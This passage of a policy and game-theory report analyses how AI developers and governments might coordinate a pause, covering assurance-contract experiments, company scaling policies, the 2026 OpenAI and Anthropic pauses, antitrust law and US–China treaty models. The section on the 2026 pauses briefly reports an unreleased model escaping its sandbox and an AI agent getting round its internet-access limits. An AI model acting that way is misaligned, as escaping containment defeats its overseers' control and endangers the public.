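| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 164 | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of any pledge | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 165 | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 234 | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The difference between them could be chance, but the early bonus was clearly cheaper for the sponsor. When the bonus covered the whole two minutes, many students waited until the last few seconds, and some groups narrowly missed the target. Without a bonus, slow campaigns rarely recovered, because students tended to hold back their money when they saw others giving little. With a smaller early bonus of 10 percent, only 44 of 90 campaigns reached their target, a rate barely higher than with no bonus.

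Cason and colleagues also calculated whether bonuses would pay for themselves. If the good cost the sponsor 250, the early bonus raised the average return per campaign from about 25 to 32. At a cost of 273, the return was about 16 with or without it. The bonus payable at any time lowered returns at both costs. These differences are modest given the uncertainty in the estimates, but the early bonus evidently didn't cause the sponsor large losses.

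A third of campaigns failed even with the early bonus, although every project was worth far more than it cost. Campaigns also succeeded less often as the students gained experience, because they increasingly waited until the last moment to pledge. An AI pause would be harder to arrange, since some developers may think it would do more harm than good.

### Small attempts outside the laboratory

The known real-world uses are tiny. A blogger, Panickssery, asked readers to send him $20 each towards a book review and promised to return $25 if fewer than ten did. Nine did, and he lost $45. He then tried to fund weekly dinners in Berkeley, offering contributors a 25 percent return if he missed his target. In *Dominant Assurance Contract Experiment #2*, he invited people who lived elsewhere to contribute if they thought he would miss it. *Update 2 to Dominant Assurance Contract Platform EnsureDone*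 announced a website for such contracts, which launched with three projects.

In August 2026, Tabarrok still cited laboratory experiments as the evidence that refund bonuses work, in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). Nobody appears to have tried a dominant assurance contract for an AI pause or published a detailed plan for one. An appeal for a funding platform, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023), mentioned AI safety only as research that the contracts might fund.

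### What happens after everyone signs

A dike protects the town once it is built, but developers have to keep a pause going every day. Suppose all four sign, the pause begins, and one of them secretly trains a new model. The cheat gets 12 and the other three get 0. The sponsor pays nothing, because the bonus is only for developers that offered to pause when too few others would join. S is therefore still 0 and exposure is still 4.

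This also weakens the case for signing. If the other three developers sign, a developer that thinks the chance of someone else cheating is above 55 percent does better to refuse. A larger bonus can't change that, because it is paid only when too few developers sign. Tabarrok's proof also assumes that the sponsor delivers the good. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), he allowed that fleets and armies may need different institutions from bridges and canals. A pause between rivals is more like the fleets and armies.

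A second clause could cover cheating. Bitcoin Wiki's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* describes a design in which the seller pays contributors if it raises too little money, or if it raises enough but fails to deliver. Two of three independent arbitrators decide whether it has delivered. In an AI contract, the developers would fund the second payment. Each would pay a deposit on signing and get it back, with the bonus, if too few others signed. If the pause began and the arbitrators found that one developer had cheated, the other three would share its deposit.

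With a cheat certain to be caught, the deposit each developer would need depends on its purpose:

| Purpose | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| Deter a developer that wants the pause from cheating | More than 2 |
| Make a developer that plans to cheat regret signing if the others sign | More than 7.5 |
| Leave the three victims as well off as in an open race | 13.5 |

Compensation requires the largest deposit because three victims share it, and each has lost 4 plus the 0.5 it spent on signing. With seven developers and the same losses, the deposit would have to be 27 because six victims would share it. A contract could reasonably aim for deterrence and leave full compensation to a government.

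### Fitting the contract to an AI pause

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain everyone. People in that position should be willing to sign an agreement that binds them only if their rivals sign too.

The quorum depends partly on how long the pause would last. According to Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the developers they distrusted were two to five months behind the leaders. A pause of a month or two might work without those developers, but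 a pause of a year would give them time to take the lead.

The contract could also separate signing from pausing. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, developers agree on the conditions collectively. In another, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies stop if any model fails. Developers could then sign before they know whose model will fail first. The bonus should depend on whether enough developers sign by the deadline, because a sponsor that paid whenever no pause happened would be paying companies for building safe models.

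The sponsor, which could be a government, a foundation or even one of the developers, should put the bonus money in escrow first. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025), sponsors with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, and investors treat the offer as good news. Developers might likewise take an offer as a sign that a pause is likely to succeed if the sponsor had talked to all of them. They would learn less from an offer by a foundation that could easily afford to lose the money.

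How large the bonus must be is very uncertain. In theory, it only has to exceed the cost of signing, which might be a few million dollars in legal fees. But the leading developers each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. For a company with annual revenue of $60 billion, $10 million is about an hour and a half's income, so a bonus of that size might not get anyone's attention. The laboratory bonuses were proportional to what people pledged. If a six-month pause would cost the same company $6 billion in delayed sales, a 20 percent bonus would be $1.2 billion, and the sponsor would owe $3.6 billion if three such companies signed and the contract failed. Few foundations could pay that. It also seems doubtful that a percentage that worked on students would persuade a company board.

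### Signing for the bonus and arranging to fail

Large bonuses attract developers that don't want a pause. Suppose a joint pause would leave one developer 3 worse off than an open race. With a bonus of 1 and a signing cost of 0.5, it gains 0.5 if the contract fails and loses 3.5 if the pause begins, so it should sign only if the chance that the other three sign is below 12.5 percent. With a bonus of 4, it should sign if that chance is below 50 percent. Panickssery could tolerate people who bet against him, because they had already paid and would lose their money if he reached his target. But a developer that signs for the bonus and ends up in a pause can try to cheat, which is another reason to collect deposits at the start.

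Developers could also make the contract fail on purpose by having three sign and the fourth refuse, and then divide the bonuses among themselves. If all four want the pause, this pays only when the bonus is above about 8, because together they give up a pause worth 22 to them after signing costs. If none of them wants the pause, they profit from any bonus above the signing cost, and could do so each time the sponsor repeated the offer. A sponsor can limit the loss by offering once and keeping the bonus small.

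Outside bets create another temptation, because anyone who knew that a developer was about to refuse could profit, even if the stakes were too small to interest a company. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, for example, sets out rules for an event contract that the exchange would settle using announcements from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and reporting in The New York Times.

Companies might not be able to sign at all without official permission, since, as Lawfare warns, a coordinated pause raises antitrust questions.

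### A pledge among researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a contract for individual employees instead. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier developer did the same. A website would verify the signers, keep their names secret and publish running totals until the quorum was reached. The list of developers includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and five American companies. This is an ordinary assurance contract with no bonus. Its author was asking for comments on the proposal and could not lead the project.

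A quorum at every company could be hard to reach. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi, 2026) reports that 1,095 people, about 4 percent of the staff at the companies counted, signed an open letter in July 2026. The share at Google and DeepMind was 1.9 percent. Signing a letter is also much less risky than walking out.

A bonus might suit researchers better than companies, because the group is large and signing is risky even if the pledge fails. An employer might discover who signed, and according to the proposal, no way of checking a work email address is completely safe. Paying $10,000 each to as many people as signed the July letter would cost about $11 million, which a foundation could afford. But the payments would leave a record of who signed, even after a failed attempt in which everyone had expected to stay anonymous.

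Researchers face greater danger if the pledge succeeds. They could lose their jobs for walking out, and foreigners on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new employer. The sponsor pays the bonus only if the pledge fails, so it would also need a fund for wages and legal help.

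## AI companies: leads, restart capacity and conditional pledges

No sponsor has offered AI companies a bonus for agreeing to pause, but several companies have written down how their safety measures depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026, which gives a first indication of what a company loses by pausing and how quickly it can start again.

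### From a promise to a condition

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set safeguards for each level of AI capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company committed to pause if the safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what other developers did.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which contained an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company argues that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

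The appendix commits Anthropic to three things:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own work until it does.
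- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Although this is close to a doubling, Anthropic's definition also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest long stretch seen without much help from AI, so the first two commitments may not apply yet.

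Neither would apply in a close race against a careless rival, the case people worry about most. Anthropic could then keep building models, even if AI as a whole posed a high risk, by arguing that its own added relatively little to a danger others had already created. It would have to publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also says it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

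Other companies have written similar clauses. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI could lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. Its safeguards also had to stay stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

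OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

| Clause | If a rival races | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays while clearly ahead | The delay ends when the lead does | Condition, with the lead as a hedge |
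| Anthropic matches careful competitors | The commitment does not apply | Condition |
| Anthropic copies cheap safeguards | It still applies, but requires no delay | Condition |
| Anthropic weighs only its own added risk | Anthropic may continue, with approval | Exit from restraint |
| OpenAI adjusts its safeguards | OpenAI may lower them, within limits | Exit from restraint |
| Google DeepMind looks to the rest of the field | It may not adopt some measures | Condition |
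| OpenAI assists a project close to success | OpenAI stops competing, if the project qualifies | Exit from the race |

OpenAI's charter could slow a race near its end, because a leader whose main rival had dropped out could slow down with less risk of being overtaken. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and companies tend to think they are more careful than their competitors. The promise also rewards whoever gets ahead, so a rival that expects to qualify has another reason to hurry.

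### What a condition does to the payoffs

Most of these clauses protect a company by letting it end its restraint. In the standard example, where R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, if the restrainer joins the race halfway through and payoffs build up evenly over time, it gets 2 instead of 0 and its rival gets 6 instead of 8. Exposure falls from 4 to 2, the gain from keeping faith rises from 2 to 4, and the trust threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The condition also acts as a penalty on the rival, which can exploit the restrainer for only half as long.

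All of this depends on a company noticing its rival's conduct in time and judging it fairly. A company that wants to resume has an incentive to conclude that it has lost its lead. Anthropic's second commitment also depends on every relevant competitor. If there are three, and each is independently 80 percent likely to provide strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all three will do so is only about half. Two companies with the same clause could each wait for the other to go first.

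*responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who pushed for the new policy, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that the old text read as unconditional, so the change is massive. That seems a fair reading of the text. Still, rivals could never have relied fully on a promise that Anthropic was free to revise, and with an openly stated condition they can at least see what they would have to do.

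### The pauses of 2026

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. In 2026 two companies paused some of their work without waiting for an agreement.

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI described a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

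OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it later called a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. This pause also followed security failures, including one in which an AI agent got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Around the start of December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

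Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It says no incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one frontier model.

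| Pause | What stopped | What kept running | Where staff or resources went | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training for release; largest planned run | Existing products | Safety | Two weeks; largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Existing products | Safety and security | Unclear by December |
| Anthropic, autumn | Start of pretraining; general release of new frontier models | Existing products | Security and monitoring | Pretraining in January at the earliest |

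Both companies kept selling their existing models, which makes these pauses much cheaper than a shutdown. OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power for existing subscribers. A company in that position may recover some of the cost of a training pause if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

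Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described its delay, so investors did not obviously punish the company for it. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public earlier in November.

### Keeping the team together

A company that dismissed its researchers during a pause would need months to replace them, and rivals might hire them in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic moved people or other resources to safety work instead. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This hedge wastes less than keeping a nuclear test site on standby, because the reassigned people and resources do useful work during the pause.

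This hedge could also help a company cheat. Engineers who are securing its computers can return to training models, and a rival would struggle to tell from outside which they were doing. The number of researchers a company employs is therefore poor evidence of restraint. The computing power it uses for training would be better evidence if anyone could measure it.

OpenAI's August pause shows that a frontier company can restart large training runs after a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about a pause of six months or a year, during which researchers who want to build new models might leave and the company's methods could fall behind. The United States was slow to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after its much longer pause, partly because it had not stayed ready to conduct them.

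The size of a company's lead limits how long it can safely stop. If the lead is two to five months, as the LessWrong commenter estimated, a six-week delay would use up between 28 and 69 percent of it, assuming the developers behind kept their pace. The leader could probably stay ahead after one such delay, but perhaps not after three in a row.

### Calls to slow down together

In July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. This is a smaller request than asking their employers to stop development. The letter had 1,386 signers by September, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

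Amodei then published an essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and in October agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult.

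On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

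Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new model every 90 days and could do nothing on the next one during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 16 percent and 60 to 90 days by 67 to 100 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a fuller policy framework on the pace of development.

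OpenAI published its own essay hours after Amodei's. It proposed shared standards requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, so that cautious companies would not fall behind. These standards would lower T for everyone. OpenAI favours a threshold based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare scores and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to Webtekno, the essay proposed no way to enforce the limits.

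thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's strategy as a whole. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. The critic replies that the company's own progress also pulls them into racing faster, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for what it is building. If so, holding on to a lead as protection for a future pause could bring forward the danger that makes the pause necessary.

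### When two companies would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two profit-seeking companies could pace AI development without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. When the more capable company gets ahead of the safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

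A company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. Its profit therefore rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. A company that pauses keeps its capability and can restart immediately.

Companies pace when they advance only as fast as safety research. If one company is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to wait for it. Once the companies are level, they pace together if safety research has kept up with them. If they are a little ahead of the research, they pause until it catches up and then pace. If they are too far ahead, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race.

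What they do in the end depends on λ, a summary of the disaster rate they would face by racing. There are two boundaries:

- Racing together makes each company's profit grow faster than pacing together does, by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this, the extra growth outweighs the danger and permanent pacing is not stable.
- A leader that slows while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. If λ is above this, slowing down pays even against a racing rival, so permanent racing is not stable.

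Between the two boundaries, both racing and pacing are stable, so this is an assurance game. Faster safety research, more danger and greater patience all favour pacing. In one version of the model, danger rises steadily with the distance from safety, and racing remains stable in some range even when safety research is very fast.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. They set λ at 0.9. The leader starts level with safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. If it slows to the pace of safety research, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the leader then finds its rival still racing and immediately races too, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

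The leader loses only about 1.5 percent if it slows down and its rival does not pace after catching up. The same equations give 0.3699 if the rival does pace, so the leader's potential gain is almost five times its potential loss. It should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 17 percent likely to pace.

Anthropic's commitment to delay until it no longer has a lead resembles the leader's slowdown in this example. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what both companies do once they are level. Anthropic's commitment leaves that open unless the rival can also make a strong case for its safety.

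### What depends on an instant restart

The loss is small only if the leader can return to full speed at once. A leader that stays at half speed for a while after its rival passes it falls behind for good.

| Leader's choice | Follower after catching up | Leader's payoff | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Never catches up | 0.3448 | – |
| Slows down | Paces | 0.3699 | – |
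| Slows down, then races at once | Races | 0.3396 | 17% |
| Slows down, then races after a further 0.1 units | Races | 0.3240 | 45% |
| Slows down, then races after a further 0.2 units | Races | 0.3137 | 55% |

A leader that can restart at once has little to lose. But a restart delay half as long as the follower took to catch up raises the threshold from 17 to 45 percent, so restart capacity matters a great deal.

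Some of the model's results survive without it. At low risk, a company that wants to race never pauses, so its ability to restart is irrelevant. At intermediate risk, pacing can rest on the threat that any company that speeds up will face a racing rival, and a slow restart weakens that threat. At high risk, racing breaks down because a leader can gain from pausing briefly and then resuming, so a slow restart could keep a race going at levels of danger where it would otherwise stop. (In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied a race in which a company that stops can never start again.)

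The model omits the possibility that staff leave during a pause, and it includes only two companies. A third developer that did not care about the disaster could keep advancing frontier AI even if the other two held back.

### Hidden progress

Companies usually build and use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between internal progress and deployment. During the lag, a company can race without its rival noticing, but it earns no profits from the new capability until it deploys. By the time the rival responds, the company that raced has a lead that the rival can never close.

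The next table uses the same values of g, α, β and patience as before, but holds the disaster rate constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. It gives the lag in profit doublings, where one doubling is the time a company would need to double its profit by racing against a rival that stood still.

| Disaster rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.25 doublings |
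| 0.75 | 0.77 doublings |
| 0.9 | 1.8 doublings |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The values are illustrative, but the pattern is useful. Even a short period of hidden progress can end pacing when disaster is only just likely enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the risk of disaster is high, a company would endanger itself by racing ahead, so it paces even if nobody is watching.

The time a rival needs to restart adds to the lag, as it did in nuclear rearmament, because the cheat stays ahead until the rival both notices and responds. At a disaster rate of 0.75, if the rival needed half a doubling to restart, the deployment lag could be no more than about a quarter of a doubling.

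A pause in public releases can therefore make pacing harder to sustain if internal development continues, because rivals see less of what the company can do. Anthropic paused general releases, but it also delayed training and let in METR's evaluators, and both steps help. An evaluator who reports on internal models effectively shortens the lag, but this helps only if rivals learn enough from the evaluator to react. A confidential report to the company's own board would not help.

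### Competition law

A joint pause raises an antitrust problem because it closely resembles a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, under the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest examples. A promise between competitors not to develop or release new models could count as an agreement to limit output.

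Even a court that agreed to weigh the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it of years in court, triple damages and claims by state officials who need not follow federal policy.

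The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer that stops because its model failed a test notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.
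- If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, they run the greatest risk that a court will condemn it outright.

Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause trustworthy by lowering a company's exposure or raising its confidence in its rivals. They are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement, because they show that the companies have bound themselves to each other. Anthropic's policy on competitors carries less legal risk because the company adopted it alone. A court might still infer an agreement if several companies published matching conditions and then acted on them together.

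Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and new guidelines could specify when a safety pause deserves a full weighing of its benefits. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not stop private lawsuits or state enforcement. He considers an act of Congress the cleaner solution. If the law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, their compliance would not be a conspiracy. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

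In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. Amodei's November proposal would have Congress address the pace of development directly, which could give companies the legal protection they lack. It could also lower T by punishing any American developer that raced ahead, though it would not apply to developers in China.

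## A US–China pause on frontier AI

An American law that slowed every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, and have drafted a treaty under which both countries would stop together.

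Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, has the same aim. *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays the arrival of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040.

### What each country would keep

Under Plan A, the two governments control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections.

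Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models in these data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. The countries then use those AIs for safety research and start building more capable ones around 2040.

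MIRI's draft would stop development much earlier. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Training some of the models released in 2025 took four or five times that many. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries may keep running the models they already have, but any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

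| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nearly all in audited data centres | Larger clusters in monitored facilities |
| Training | Continues under a shared limit, then pauses in the mid-2030s | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Researchers | Keep working, but openly | Must stop research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Models each side keeps | Up to the level of top human experts | Existing models and approved small or specialised ones |
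| What each side gives up | Secrecy and the freedom to pull ahead | The same, plus frontier research |
| Agreed restart | Around 2040 | When safety research has a record of success, perhaps after decades |

The two plans differ most in how they treat researchers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. They therefore want to ban the research behind these improvements. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

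Plan A lets the research continue but makes it public, so no company gains much by keeping a discovery to itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's supporters expect any agreement to collapse if it lasts fifty years, so they want to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

Either way, both countries keep most of their chips, which would let them break the agreement quickly. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at half speed, would need less than six hours, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in about 23 days. A government could therefore expel the inspectors and exceed the limit the same day. Its research teams would probably take longer to recover, especially after decades without frontier work.

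Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

### A follower chasing a halted leader

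How long a betrayed country would have to respond depends partly on how its rival makes progress. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist at Texas A&M University models a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version of the model,

follower's speed = a + δ × gap,

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

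ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

A follower that is six months behind can therefore need much longer than six months to catch up. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower at first closes 16.7 units a month, 13.3 by copying and 3.4 through its own research. Copying slows as there is less left to copy, so the follower closes about 69 units in the first six months and needs another six months to close the last 31.

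Gan uses a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. Together they imply that diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

A leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months and keep its lead. In Gan's simulation, a leader that spends those months on safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length cuts it slightly further, to 27 percent, but a joint pause can last longer. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can remove the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the lone pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 99 to 94 percent.

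The 12-month catch-up time shrinks as chips accumulate. Gan assumes that each country's installed computing power doubles every six months, even while both have stopped developing more capable AI. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. After two years of pause, a follower that cheats can do its own research four times as fast as at the start. It is still as far behind the leader in capability, but it now needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

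### How much warning is enough

Gan's "response window" is the time left to act on a secret advance. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which is zero in his main example. Inspectors must find the cheating within that window.

His payoffs, in the notation used so far, are R = 2.5, S = 0.6, T = 3.2 and P = 1 for each country. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would race if nobody monitored them. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the victim restarts and both get P. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is at least

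(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

Suppose inspectors would uncover a breach at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. At the start, when w is 12, the minimum rate is 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

Monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains from a joint pause. That gain is R − P, or 1.5, and Gan sets the cost at 27m, so neither country will agree to an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. An m of 0.056 deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

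| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it | Better than a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost each country more than it gained from the pause.

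Deterrence is also a low standard for monitoring, because at the minimum level that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold this to 10 percent, a government would need about 0.19 discoveries a month at the start, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

Gan's condition applies to countries that already expect each other to comply. Joint racing is still stable, so it also matters how much trust each country needs. Gan does not calculate this, but his payoffs imply an answer. Monitoring lowers T because a cheat may be caught, and raises S because the victim may be able to respond. If the countries buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, their trust thresholds are:

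| Months into the pause | Leader's threshold | Follower's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 6 | 38% | 45% |
| 12 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 42% | 92% |

Restraint is risk dominant only while the two thresholds add up to less than 100 percent, which they do until about month 12. A pause between suspicious governments might therefore fail well before month 18.9. Even the early figures are too favorable to restraint, because at this level of monitoring the inspections use up everything the countries gain from the pause. With the minimum monitoring, the follower's threshold is 100 percent from the start.

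### What moves the date

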